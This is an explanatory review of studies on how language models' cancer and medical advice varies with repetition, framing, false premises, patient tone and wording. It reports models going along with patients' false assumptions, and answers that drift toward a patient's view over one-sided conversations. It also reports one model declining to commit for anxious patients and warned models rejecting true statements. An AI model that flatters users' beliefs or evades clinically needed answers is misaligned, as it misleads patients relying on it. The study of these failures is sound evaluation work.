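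Taking the majority of several answers may not improve a model's overall accuracy. Suppose a model has only two options and picks the right one 60% of the time for one patient. The majority of three answers will be right 65% of the time. For another patient, the model picks the right option only 40% of the time, and the majority will be right 35% of the time. Voting makes the model's usual choice more likely to be the final answer, whether or not it is right, so gains for some patients can cancel out losses for others.

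### Why reported consistency runs from 32% to 100%

Konzmann and colleagues report consistency of 32% in one tumour board study and 100% in another. Neither is comparable with the results above, and the 100% figure is doubtful.

The 32% comes from *Accuracy and Reproducibility of ChatGPT Responses to Breast Cancer Tumor Board Patients* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which different users put each of 362 cases to GPT-4, three times in all. The three answers were entirely consistent for 116 patients. The comparison included formatting, so answers that recommended the same treatment in a different layout could count as inconsistent. But some differences did affect the treatment advice. In one example, reprinted by OncoDaily (2025), a 43-year-old woman had hormone-sensitive breast cancer that had spread to her bones. Only one of the three answers recommended a CDK4/6 inhibitor, a standard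 type of drug for this disease, and only one recommended drugs to protect her bones.

Konzmann and colleagues attribute the 100% figure to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and cite *Assessing the use of the novel tool Claude 3* by Schmidl, Hütten and colleagues (2024). That article is about a different model, Claude 3 Opus. Schmidl's team tried eight wordings of the treatment question and used the best-scoring one for 50 patients, but the article describes no repeat runs. Until someone traces the figure to a test, it is poor evidence that any chatbot gives perfectly stable cancer advice.

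ChatGPT-5, a newer model than GPT-4, did little better than 32% on a similarly demanding test. In *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)*, Asoglu, Kose and colleagues (2026) asked the model three times on the same day about each of 242 women with gynaecological cancers. Its core recommendations were identical for only 90 women (37.2%). The average similarity score was 4.06 out of 5, though, so many of the differences must have been small. The variation mostly concerned drug treatment in about a third of the 152 inconsistent cases and surgery in 35 (23%). Answers were consistent more often for early-stage disease (42.8%) than for advanced disease (28.9%).

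Asoglu and colleagues had asked for a treatment plan, reasons, alternatives, genetic tests and a follow-up schedule. An answer with so many parts can vary in many more ways than a choice from Jo and colleagues' five options.

Measured consistency also depends on the number of runs. If a model picks one treatment 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, two answers will agree 82% of the time, three will all agree 73% of the time, and ten will all agree only 35% of the time. A researcher who ran the model ten times would therefore report much lower consistency than one who ran it twice, even though the model was equally steady in both cases.

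### Can consistency predict a correct answer?

Inconsistent advice might still be a useful warning. If a model gives five different treatments in ten attempts, at least some must be second-best, and a doctor would have reason to check. Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025), in *CancerGUIDE*, tested how useful this warning can be.

Thirteen oncologists read the records of 121 patients with non-small cell lung cancer. The NCCN guideline works like a branching series of questions, and the oncologists followed it to a treatment for each patient, which took 46.5 minutes on average. The team then gave the same records to six models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort, and ran each ten times.

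Even the best performers, GPT-5 at medium effort and OpenAI's o3, chose the same treatment as the oncologists for only 36.4% of patients. The worst model did so for 11.2%. The test was strict because the paths led to 48 different treatments. The oncologists didn't always agree with each other either. When two of them independently read the same 11 records, they chose the same treatment for 7.

Unell and colleagues next tried to predict which of the models' answers were right. They measured how often a model's ten runs ended in the same treatment and how many of the models followed the same path. They put these measurements into a statistical formula that estimated the probability that an answer was correct. The team fitted the formula to 70% of the data and tested it on the rest.

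The formula's average AUROC was 0.804. AUROC is the chance that the formula gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect formula 1. Agreement between models was the strongest signal, which fits the finding by Tan and colleagues that a second model often doesn't share an error the first one keeps repeating.

A score of 0.80 is useful, but it leaves plenty of room for confident mistakes. Here is an invented set of 100 patients that would produce the same score if steadiness were the only signal:

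| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Nearly the same treatment every time** | 27 | 9 |
| **Treatment varied** | 9 | 55 |

Answers that stay the same when the question is repeated are right 75% of the time, compared with 14% for answers that change, so doctors have good reason to trust consistent answers more. But a quarter of the consistent answers are wrong, and asking again would only produce the same mistake.

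The same table helps explain another result from *CancerGUIDE*. The team scored each model without using the oncologists' answers, essentially by counting the patients for whom at least 90% of its runs agreed. These scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the models' real accuracy and ranked the models in much the same order. In the invented example, the model is steady for 36 patients and right for 36, so the estimate of its overall accuracy would be perfect. But the model would still be wrong about nine of the patients for whom it was steady, so a good estimate of average accuracy doesn't show whether the advice to any one patient is right.

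How well consistency predicts accuracy also depends on the model. The correlation between the two was 0.935 for GPT-5 at medium effort but only 0.129 for DeepSeek-R1. Using only DeepSeek-R1's agreement with itself, the formula scored 0.582, not much better than chance. The highest score, 0.981, was for a Llama model whose errors were easy to predict because it was wrong for 89% of patients. Across all the models, only about 40% of errors occurred at the five points where a model's own runs disagreed most. Staging was a common source of error.

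Comparisons between models differ on whether consistency goes with accuracy. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran six models ten times each on 150 general medical exam questions. The most consistent model, Google's MedGemma, was also the most accurate, and the least consistent, OpenBioLLM, was the least accurate. Mancoridis and Hitzig linked higher self-consistency to more medical mistakes, but they allowed for exam performance, so the two findings can both hold. They also found that a model's consistency on a particular medical concept did not predict how prone it was to mistakes about that concept.

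Bolla and colleagues also asked the models to name the key clinical facts behind each exam answer. The models chose the same option in most runs, but any two runs shared only about 3% to 14% of their key facts. Part of this difference may come from different names for the same fact. Even so, counting only the final choice can make a model look very stable when its explanation changes almost every time.

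## Positive and negative questions about the same trial evidence

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) both reworded and repeated their questions in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, whereas Chen and colleagues only reworded theirs and Jo and colleagues only repeated theirs. The study gave eight models opposite versions of a question, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?", and measured how often the two answers reached the same conclusion. For comparison, it also collected two answers to the positive version.

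A chatbot that looks up sources may find different ones when a question is reworded slightly. To rule this out, the team put the same trial abstracts (short summaries of clinical trials) into the prompt every time. The model had to answer from them in about 150 words and cite the ones it used.

The trials came from 368 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that combines the evidence on medical treatments. Most of the reviews were not about cancer, and the largest group concerned neurology and pain. The team inserted each review's treatment and condition into 16 pairs of templates. Twelve were pairs of single questions, and the other four came from a four-message conversation with a positive and a negative version. This made 5,888 pairs, and another 726 in plain language brought the total to 6,614. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and six open models, two of them specialised in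 medicine.

### How an AI judge compared the answers

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that was not one of the eight models tested, labelled each answer's conclusion. For a drug against fatigue, for example, it labelled the share of patients who improve with the drug as higher than with a placebo, lower, the same or "uncertain". Two answers counted as agreeing if they received the same label, even if the rest of their content differed.

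An answer labelled "same" and one labelled "uncertain" counted as a disagreement, just like "higher" and "lower", so not every disagreement was a flat contradiction. These are the average agreement rates across the eight models:

| Questions | Positive question asked twice | Positive and negative question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technical questions | 76.2% | 72.0% | 4.2 points |
| Single questions only | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 points |
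| Conversations only | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 points |

Answers to positive and negative versions of a question disagreed 28% of the time, compared with 23.8% for two answers to the identical question. The positive or negative wording, called *framing*, therefore added only 4.2 percentage points of disagreement. This effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, because agreement fell in all eight models and each condition had about 47,000 pairs of answers.

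### Why 4 points can hide a larger change

A small drop in agreement can come from a much larger change in the answers. In the invented example of the stage III colon cancer patient, rewording the question lowered the probability that the AI would answer "three months" of chemotherapy from 55% to 45%. Two answers to the same wording would agree 50.5% of the time, and two answers to different wordings would agree 49.5% of the time, a drop of only one percentage point.

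If there are two possible conclusions, and *p* and *q* are the probabilities of one of them under the two wordings, then

average agreement within each wording − agreement between wordings = (*p* − *q*)².

By this formula, a gap of 4 points could mean that the framing moved the probability by 20 points for every question. It could also mean that the framing completely reversed the conclusion for one question in 25 and had no effect on the rest. The difference would matter to a patient, but an average doesn't show which happened.

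The formula requires repeated answers to both wordings, but Yun and colleagues repeated only the positive one. Suppose 70% of a model's answers to the positive question conclude that a treatment works, and 90% of its answers to the negative question do. Two answers to the positive question would agree 58% of the time, while an answer to the positive question and an answer to the negative one would agree 66% of the time. The rewording would appear to make the model more consistent, even though it changed the conclusion in a fifth of cases. If the percentages were swapped, the same method would exaggerate the effect. The 4.2 points are therefore good evidence that framing matters, but only a rough measure of how much.

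Some of the pairs also differ in more than wording. Studies showing that a treatment is good and studies showing that it is harmful can both exist, so a question about one is not a rewording of a question about the other. Other pairs change the facts: a friend says in one version that the treatment worked and in the other that it didn't. By contrast, "Is X worth the money for Y?" and "Is X not worth the money for Y?" call for the same judgement.

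Framing had its largest effect on the question pair "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" Yun and colleagues suggest that such open questions leave the model to weigh the evidence itself, which gives the wording more influence. Another possible reason is that "how ineffective" presupposes that the treatment works badly.

### Longer conversations

In the conversations, the user first asked how effective or ineffective the treatment was, then described a friend's experience and online testimonials, all good or all bad. In the third message, the user concluded that they should or shouldn't have the treatment and asked the model to confirm that it was safe or dangerous. In the last, the user thanked the model for recommending the treatment or advising against it, whatever the model had said.

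The gap generally widened as the conversation continued, although GPT-5.1 and one of the medical models were exceptions. The gap averaged 7.7 points over the four messages, compared with 3.0 for single questions. Yun and colleagues did not report a direct test of that difference, but it is about seven standard errors based on their regression results, far more than chance would explain if the answers were independent.

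Most of the wider gap came from greater agreement between answers with the same slant, which was 3.0 points higher than for single questions. Agreement between answers with opposite slants was 1.7 points lower. This pattern would be expected if the conversations were persuading the model, since a one-sided conversation would push its answers towards one conclusion. A patient who repeated such a conversation might be reassured by the chatbot's consistent answers, even though they were consistent partly because they reflected the patient's own view.

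### From uterine carcinosarcoma to womb cancer

Yun and colleagues also tested whether plain language makes framing effects worse. One of their technical questions was "Does adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy work for uterine carcinosarcoma?" The plain version was "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?"

When the framing changed, agreement fell from 75.5% to 71.9% for plain questions and from 76.1% to 71.5% for technical ones. The difference between the two styles was not statistically significant. But the test only compared how often answers agreed within each style, so it does not show whether the plain question led to the same conclusion as the technical one.

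In the womb cancer example, it might not, because the abstracts in the prompt made it clear which disease the question was about. Uterine carcinosarcoma is a rare, aggressive cancer, and most womb cancers are other kinds, which doctors treat differently. Without the abstracts, a chatbot could easily answer about a more common cancer.

Even the technical question is hard to answer with one label, because an answer could fairly report a benefit or no difference, depending on which trials it emphasised. The Cochrane review covered three trials with 579 women. In two of them, women who received a combination of drugs had a lower risk of death than women who received one drug. The third found no significant difference in survival between abdominal radiotherapy and chemotherapy.

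### How the judge's mistakes affect the result

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, may have caused some of the disagreement by mislabelling answers. On a test with five options, it chose the right conclusion for 66.7% of 216 questions. Labelling one short answer should be easier, but the team did not systematically check the labels by hand.

Suppose the judge labelled 90% of answers correctly and chose a wrong label at random for the rest. Two answers with the same conclusion would then receive the same label only about 81% of the time. Correcting the published figures for these errors would give a real disagreement rate of about 7% when the same question was repeated and 12% when opposite questions were asked. Most of the apparent variation between runs would then come from the judge's errors, and framing would nearly double the true disagreement.

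The 90% is an invented figure, and real mistakes are unlikely to be random. If the judge gives two similar answers the same wrong label, its mistakes add less disagreement than random ones would. The judge may also have made more mistakes on the negative questions, because "No" in reply to "Does X not work for Y?" can mean that the treatment works or that it doesn't. Such mistakes would make the framing effect look larger than it is.

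### Similar support for different conclusions

In most of the cancer studies so far, answers shared a main recommendation but differed in the details. Yun and colleagues found signs of the reverse. They measured how similar each pair of answers was in overall meaning, and how many named things, citations and numbers they shared. If one answer cites trials 1, 2 and 3 and the other cites trials 1, 2 and 4, they share two of four different citations, an overlap of 0.5.

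Answers to the positive and negative questions scored almost as high on these measures as two answers to the positive question. Citation overlap was 0 to 0.04 lower, depending on the model, similarity in meaning was 0.01 to 0.03 lower, and overlap in named things was up to 0.09 lower. But answers to the opposite questions reached different conclusions more often.

Two answers can discuss the same drugs and cite the same trials but contradict each other. For example, "Chemotherapy improved survival in trial 2" and "Chemotherapy did not improve survival in trial 2" share a citation and nearly all their words. Matching drugs and citations therefore don't show that the answers agree, or that the trials support either of them.

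But the averages don't show how similar the conflicting answers were. If citation overlap were normally 0.7 and an extra 4% of pairs had no citations in common, the average would fall by only 0.03. Small changes in the averages could therefore hide large differences in the pairs where framing changed the conclusion.

### When the question contains a false assumption

Cancer patients' questions can contain more dangerous assumptions than the one in "How ineffective is X?" *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient with bladder cancer that has grown into the muscle. The patient has heard that it requires immediate surgery and asks how to speed up recovery. Some patients can instead keep their bladder by having chemotherapy and radiotherapy after a smaller operation. An answer about exercise and nutrition could be correct in every sentence and still not mention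 this option.

A grader who checks each statement would find nothing wrong, because the fault is in what the answer leaves out. The same is true of another example, in which a 70-year-old woman has advanced lymphoma and her companions have told her that she will get no treatment. When her child asks what to expect, the chatbot describes palliative and hospice care but doesn't mention that some lymphomas are curable even at an advanced stage.

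Zhu and colleagues first noticed the problem in a small study of real patients' questions. Three cancer physicians rated GPT-4-Turbo's answers 4.13 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.20 for medical social workers' answers. But the physicians also saw that the models often answered questions without correcting the misconceptions in them.

To test this on a larger scale, the team collected 994 myths about cancer treatment and used language models to turn them into patients' questions. The team kept the questions for which a model's answer did not address the false assumption. Physicians then checked 888 of these and approved 585. They found no false assumption in another 150, which the team used to test separately whether models challenge patients unnecessarily.

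GPT-4o scored each answer 1 if it fully corrected the assumption, 0 if it did so partly or unclearly, and −1 if it missed the assumption. GPT-5 fully corrected the assumption in 42.1% of its answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 41.4%, Claude 4 Sonnet in 40.0% and GPT-4o in only 5.8%. The scoring seems reliable for full corrections, because GPT-4o's scores matched those of human graders on which answers deserved a 1 in all 76 cases compared.

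These rates don't measure how often the models correct real patients, because the team deliberately chose questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed. That makes the test hard for every model and especially unfair to those three. It is still worrying that for 316 of the 585 questions, none of the 17 models fully corrected the assumption. Asking a second chatbot would not have helped with those questions, though it often exposes an error that the first keeps repeating.

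### Correcting the patient and then going along

An answer may be unsafe even if it corrects the question. For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 health questions from an online forum. In each case, the physician who replied had corrected the question instead of simply answering it. The questions cover all of medicine. In one example written in the style of the real posts, a person who has found a small bump under the arm asks for the best lymphoma treatments. A good answer would explain that the bump is probably harmless, while a list of chemotherapy and radiotherapy options would reinforce the person's fear.

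The team gave 100 of the questions to five models and scored separately whether each answer corrected a false assumption and whether it still gave advice based on that assumption.

| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Went along with it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |

The two columns add up to more than 100%, so at least 61% of GPT-5's answers and 38% of Claude's must have both corrected a false assumption and acted on one. Some questions contained several false assumptions, so an answer could have corrected one while acting on another. Physicians examined ten of GPT-5's answers that included a correction. In three of them, the correction took up no more than 5% of the text.

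Even when given a list of the false assumptions in advance, Claude went along with the question in 33% of its answers and GPT-5 in 60%, although GPT-5 corrected at least one assumption in every answer. A test that only checks for a correction, as *Cancer-Myth* does, could therefore pass an answer that also contains the harmful advice.

### The cost of warning a model

Telling a model to watch for false assumptions can help it catch them but also make it less accurate on questions that contain none. When Zhu and colleagues used an automated method to find a good warning, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on *Cancer-Myth* rose from 41% to 88%, but its accuracy on the 150 questions without a false assumption fell from 96% to 68%. (The article's abstract gives less favourable figures, but its table and the *Cancer-Myth* project page (2026) agree on these.) Adding a monitoring program to a group of GPT-4o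 assistants raised their score on false assumptions from 2% to 81% but lowered their accuracy on the other questions from 90% to 35%.

A newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, has the same difficulty. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) gave it individual assumptions from the *Cancer-Myth* questions and asked whether each was true. Depending on the settings, it rejected 93% to 98% of the false ones but accepted only 13% to 33% of the true ones. Web search did not fix this. A program that called everything false would also catch every false assumption, so a high score on false assumptions alone is weak evidence that a model can recognise them. Wang and colleagues conclude that models tend to reject what they can't verify.

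Whether a warning is worth using depends on how common false assumptions are. Wang and colleagues found false assumptions in about 13% of 100 questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The share may be higher in medicine, where patients often lack the knowledge to spot a mistake. In *What Patients Really Ask*, Xiong, Jia and colleagues (2026) found incorrect assumptions in a considerable portion of the questions they collected, and these were more likely to appear after questions that also contained incorrect assumptions.

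Given Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, the warning would increase the total number of good answers only if more than 37% of questions contained a false assumption. If 13% did, the warning would do more good than harm only if missing a false assumption were at least four times as bad as challenging a true one. Missing one is surely much worse than that when a patient wrongly believes a curable lymphoma is untreatable, but four times may be too high when someone asks how to speed up recovery after an operation. Both sets of questions were chosen to be difficult, so the break-even points could be quite different for ordinary patients.

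## The same case described in the third person and by an anxious patient

Yun and colleagues changed whether a question was worded positively or negatively. A patient's message also reveals who is asking and how that person feels, and a chatbot may respond to this even when the medical facts stay the same. The best test of this so far is *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026), which studied brain aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) rather than cancer. It is useful here because it separates the main recommendation (whether to treat the aneurysm) from a detail (which procedure to use).

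Whether to treat a brain aneurysm that hasn't burst is often a close decision. A burst aneurysm can kill, but treatment also has risks, so many patients only have regular scans. The two main treatments are clipping, in which a surgeon opens the skull and closes off the aneurysm with a metal clip, and coiling, a less invasive procedure in which a doctor threads fine coils into the aneurysm through a blood vessel.

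### Four descriptions of each patient

The team used the cases of 67 patients whom a hospital service had seen in 2025. A board of specialists, much like a tumour board, had advised observation for 49 of them, coiling for ten and clipping for eight. The researchers described each case in four ways:

- a neutral summary in the third person, as a doctor might write it
- the same facts in the patient's own voice, without emotion
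- the first-person version plus a statement that the patient was anxious about treatment
- the first-person version plus a statement that the patient was anxious about leaving the aneurysm untreated

The researchers gave every description to Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro five times each and used the most common of the five answers as the result. This produced 804 majority answers from 4,020 runs. Each row of this table covers all 67 patients.

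| Model | Description | Do not treat | Coil | Clip | No commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Third person | 35 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| | First person, neutral | 42 | 16 | 5 | 4 |
| | Anxious about treatment | 42 | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| | Anxious about no treatment | 41 | 17 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude | Third person | 44 | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| | First person, neutral | 39 | 19 | 5 | 4 |
| | Anxious about treatment | 39 | 13 | 2 | 13 |
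| | Anxious about no treatment | 41 | 16 | 3 | 7 |
| ChatGPT | Third person | 38 | 12 | 17 | 0 |
| | First person, neutral | 38 | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| | Anxious about treatment | 37 | 22 | 7 | 1 |
| | Anxious about no treatment | 35 | 28 | 4 | 0 |

"Do not treat" was the most common advice from every model under every description. Judging by that column alone, the wording made little difference, especially for ChatGPT.

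The choice of procedure was much less stable. When the same facts came from the patient instead of a doctor, Gemini's clipping recommendations fell from 17 patients to 5, and ChatGPT's fell from 17 to 8. ChatGPT's coiling recommendations rose from 12 to 21, and then to 28 when the patient was anxious about going without treatment.

The models also gave fewer definite answers. All three gave one for every patient described in the third person, but Claude didn't give one for 13 of the 67 when the patient was anxious about treatment. For ten of those 13, it had recommended treatment when the patient wrote without emotion. Narayan and colleagues attribute this to the way Anthropic trains Claude, but they didn't test that explanation.

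### Reversals behind a stable total

ChatGPT advised against treatment for 38 patients when cases were written in the third person and for the same number in the neutral first person. Between the two wordings, however, its advice changed from treatment to observation for four patients and from observation to treatment for four others. When the question was worded as coming from a patient anxious about treatment, the total fell only to 37, but the advice switched between treatment and observation for nine patients.

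These reversals may have little to do with wording. If ChatGPT recommends treatment in 60% of its answers about a patient, the majority of five answers will favour treatment 68% of the time, and two rounds of five answers to the same description will produce different majorities 43% of the time. Narayan and colleagues ran only one round for each description and published the majorities without reporting how the five answers split. ChatGPT's changes went almost equally in both directions, which is what run-to-run variation would produce.

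Changes that all go in one direction are harder to attribute to chance. When the wording changed from the third person to the first, Gemini stopped recommending treatment for seven patients and did not start recommending it for any. Among patients for whom a model recommended treatment both times, Gemini switched from clipping to coiling for six, ChatGPT for seven and Claude for three. No model switched from coiling to clipping.

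A split of seven to none would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time. The team ran seven tests of this kind, and after a strict correction for that number, only Claude's shift from treatment to no commitment (ten to none) would remain statistically significant. Still, all three models moved towards coiling, which is more convincing evidence of a shift in that direction than any single test.

### Did anxiety make the advice worse?

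The models agreed with the board for 72% to 80% of the patients for whom they gave a definite answer. A program that always answered "do not treat" would have agreed for 73%.

Hedging can look like an improvement when agreement is calculated only from the cases where the model committed to a recommendation. By that measure, Claude's agreement with the board rose from 71.6% when the cases were described in the third person to 77.8% when they were described by a patient anxious about treatment. But the number of patients for whom it agreed with the board fell from 48 to 42.

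ChatGPT recommended treatment for 29 to 32 patients, depending on how the cases were described, while the board recommended it for 18. Averaging its answers across all four descriptions would not remove this tendency to overtreat.

Narayan and colleagues conclude that anxiety moved the models away from the board's advice more often than towards it, by 18 changes to 10. That is weak evidence, because a split at least this uneven would happen about 18% of the time by chance. Their scoring rule also inflates the number of moves away, because it counts any change to an answer that differs from the board's, even if the old answer differed too. For example, if the board advised observation and ChatGPT switched from clipping to coiling, the change counts as a move away, although both answers recommended treatment. The evidence that anxiety changes the advice is therefore stronger than the evidence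 that it makes the advice worse.

All three models also referred to guidelines or research more often when the patient feared going untreated than when the patient feared treatment. The share of answers that did so rose from 38% to 56% for ChatGPT, from 48% to 66% for Claude and from 38% to 70% for Gemini. Gemini's answers to patients who feared going untreated were also unusually warm and confident, and 85% opened with empathy, compared with 40% for patients who feared treatment. A patient could easily mistake the extra references and confidence for a stronger medical case.

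### Colourful language and typing errors

Much smaller changes can affect advice too. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) found this in *The Medium is the Message*, using messages from invented cancer patients and an online health forum. They made nine kinds of change, such as adding typing errors or extra spaces, making the language more colourful, and swapping or removing signs of the patient's gender. GPT-4 and three other models, all now old, answered the messages, and the team recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician, or have a test or referral.

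Models can answer the same message differently each time, so the study measured how much more often their advice changed when the message was altered than when it was repeated unchanged. Advice about managing at home changed 12.9 percentage points more often with colourful language, 7.8 with the gender swapped and 7.0 with typing errors. MIT News, in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, reported a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to manage at home, but the underlying figure includes changes in both directions. Changes towards less care on that question rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average.

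*Sense and Sensitivity*, the follow-up by Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), compared five models with ten physicians on the same three decisions. Three physicians judged each version of a case, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The majority verdict on the original text counted as the correct answer for every version.

On the original texts, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the physicians 90.5%. GPT-4o's score fell by 10.11 points when the messages had a more colourful tone. The rewriting was mild, in one example changing "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" to "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze".

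The physicians had an advantage when they scored 90.5%, because each physician's own vote helped to decide the correct answer. At least two of three votes always match the majority, so the group could not have scored below 67%. A different set of physicians decided the correct answers for the reworded messages, so the scores would probably have dropped a little even if the rewording had not affected the physicians. They dropped by about 5 points with colourful language, compared with about 10 for GPT-4o on the same messages.

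Colourful language can change the medical meaning, since someone whose arms "really" hurt may be in more pain. The team therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where most physicians gave the same verdict on both versions. In these cases, GPT-4o lost 3.0 points on managing at home, 8.1 on visits and 5.2 on tests and referrals. That is roughly half the loss in the main analysis, and a better estimate of how often the tone led to a wrong answer from the model. Choosing cases this way almost guarantees that the physicians' verdicts stay the same, so their consistency here means little.

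One patient reported a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing and asked whether this was a side effect of treatment. The reworded message said "some difficulty" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect. The physicians wanted a visit and tests for both messages. Four of the five models, including GPT-4o, recommended neither after the rewording.

Google's MedGemma changed least, losing 1.3 points on average in the cases where the physicians' verdict stayed the same. But it was the least accurate on the original texts, at 74.2%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 84% or 85%.

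The two studies found errors in opposite directions. In the first, rewording led to less care. In the second, most models recommended more unnecessary care than the physicians did, and rewording often increased the excess. Developers therefore can't fix the problem by making a model more or less cautious overall. The second study came out in September 2026, but its models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the losses may not apply to current models. The aneurysm study used newer models and still found that wording had an effect.

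### Physicians vary more, but not for the same reasons

Some changes to a prompt make almost no difference. Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, used a 2017 survey in which 137 physicians rated how likely they were to raise subjects such as smoking, diet and cancer screening with two invented patients. Each patient had either a long visit or a short one with five minutes for prevention. The researchers asked seven models to play 137 physicians similar in age, sex and experience to those surveyed. They wrote the instructions as a paragraph, as bullet points or as a mix of both.

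This table shows the typical standard deviation of the 1-to-5 ratings, a measure of how widely they spread around their average.

| Patient and visit | Models, paragraph | Models, bullet points | Models, mixture | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient, long | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| First patient, short | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 1.39 |
| Second patient, long | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
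| Second patient, short | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 1.33 |

The layout hardly affected the spread, and the physicians varied at least about twice as much as the models. The models' rankings also matched the physicians' about equally well under all three layouts, with an average correlation of 0.83 to 0.85. This is a useful separate check because two layouts could produce the same spread around different averages.

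This is good evidence that layout alone doesn't always matter. It doesn't contradict the aneurysm study, because Avnat and colleagues changed the format of the instructions but not the patient's description.

The comparison with physicians is less fair. The 137 physicians were different people with different training, while each model was a single system that simulated all 137. Less variation was also not always better. In the short visits, the physicians were divided over whether to discuss diet, exercise or weight. On average, 38% would probably have done so, compared with 8.8% of the simulated physicians. Three of the seven models almost never would have, although such advice can add years to a patient's life.

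*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 medical students with four models on the same three decisions about home care, visits and tests. The students generally agreed with one another less than the models did, but changes in the patient's tone and gender affected their advice less. They reacted more strongly when a model had turned the case into a conversation or a summary, recommending fewer tests and more care at home.

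Some changes in a chatbot's advice are easier to excuse because doctors also disagree. Oncologists in *CancerGUIDE* sometimes chose different treatments for the same patient, so a model that switches between two such treatments may be no worse than a second opinion. But patients can't tell when a typing error has changed the chatbot's advice, whereas they know when a second opinion differs from the first.

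### When the advice should change

A patient's fear can be a good reason for different advice. If the risks of treating an aneurysm and leaving it alone are about equal, someone who lies awake worrying that it will burst may benefit more from treatment than someone who is happy to have regular scans. Narayan and colleagues compared all four descriptions with a single board decision, but the board had never considered the statements of anxiety, which the researchers had added. Some of the advice they counted as moving away from the board's decision may have been good.

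Putting the same facts in the first person adds no reason to prefer coiling to clipping, so the models' shift towards coiling looks unwarranted. The new wording could justify simpler language or a stronger suggestion to see a specialist, since the reader is now a patient.

Anxiety does give a reason to change the advice, but the change should make sense given what the patient fears. When the patient feared going without treatment, ChatGPT recommended treatment for three more patients and dropped it for none, which could be reasonable. When the patient feared treatment, ChatGPT dropped it for four patients but added it for five. Fear of a treatment is not a reason to have it, so those five changes were either run-to-run variation or mistakes.

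Claude's refusals to commit are harder to judge because the study counts useful and evasive answers as the same outcome. An answer might explain that both options are reasonable and ask what worries the patient most, which would be useful in a close decision, or it might just avoid the question.

Even when a chatbot has good reason to change its answer, it should change only some parts. The invented patient with stage III colon cancer could have three months of CAPOX or six months of FOLFOX. Both contain oxaliplatin, which can cause lasting numbness in the hands, and the risk is higher with six months. If the patient says they are a violinist, a chatbot has good reason to favour three months. If the patient is terrified of chemotherapy, the chatbot could discuss going without it, as long as it also explains that the cancer would be more likely to return. But the stage, the trial results and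 the estimated risk of recurrence should be the same however frightened the patient sounds.

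## Brief, focused and checklist requests in nasopharyngeal cancer care

Doctors also put questions to language models, and some spell out what they want in more detail than others. A busy doctor may paste in a patient's records and ask what to do next, while a more methodical one may ask for a treatment plan under five headings. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared requests like these on real cancer records. Their benchmark, NPC-RubricBench, scores the decision separately from the factual accuracy and safety of the rest of the answer, so it provides the most direct evidence so far on how the form of a request affects both.

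The benchmark covers nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat behind the nose that doctors treat mainly with radiotherapy. The team took the records of 405 patients at two hospitals in Guangzhou, China, and divided their care into six phases: work-up (deciding which tests the patient still needs), diagnosis, staging, treatment, toxicity (dealing with side effects) and follow-up. They chose at most one decision point per patient in each phase, for a total of 941. For each one, they showed the models only what the doctors knew at the time.

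### Five scores for every answer

Three radiation oncologists specified what a good answer needed in each phase. With help from a language model, the team turned these general requirements into 17,688 rubric items for individual patients, about 19 for each decision point, and specialists reviewed them. A *rubric item* is one separately checkable requirement. The items feed into five scores:

- *Decision quality*: does the answer reach the right conclusion or propose the right action?
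- *Evidence grounding*: does it pick out and use the important facts in the record?
- *Status determination*: does it judge the patient's current state correctly, and recognise when the record is too thin for a firm decision?
- *Evidence faithfulness*: does it avoid inventing or distorting facts about the patient?
- *Safety adherence*: does it avoid specific unsafe conclusions and actions, such as leaving out an essential treatment or ignoring kidney disease?

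In the treatment phase, decision quality covers the main recommendation, the order of treatments, the area to irradiate and any adjustments for the individual patient.

Here are six of the items for one patient, who had cirrhosis of the liver:

| Phase and score | In the record | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Work-up, evidence grounding | A lump on the left side of the neck for 20 days | Report the lump and how long it has been there |
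| Diagnosis, decision quality | A biopsy result | Name the exact type of carcinoma |
| Staging, status determination | A scan showing growth into the fat beside the throat, but no definite damage to the skull base | Put the tumour in category T2 and no higher |
| Treatment, status determination | Cirrhosis | Recognise that it makes chemotherapy riskier |
| Toxicity, evidence grounding | A white blood cell count of 3.84 billion per litre | Report the count accurately |
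| Follow-up, status determination | A scan with no definite tumour, but only an abdominal ultrasound to look for distant spread | Recognise that there is no definite recurrence, but that the tests are too incomplete to rule one out |

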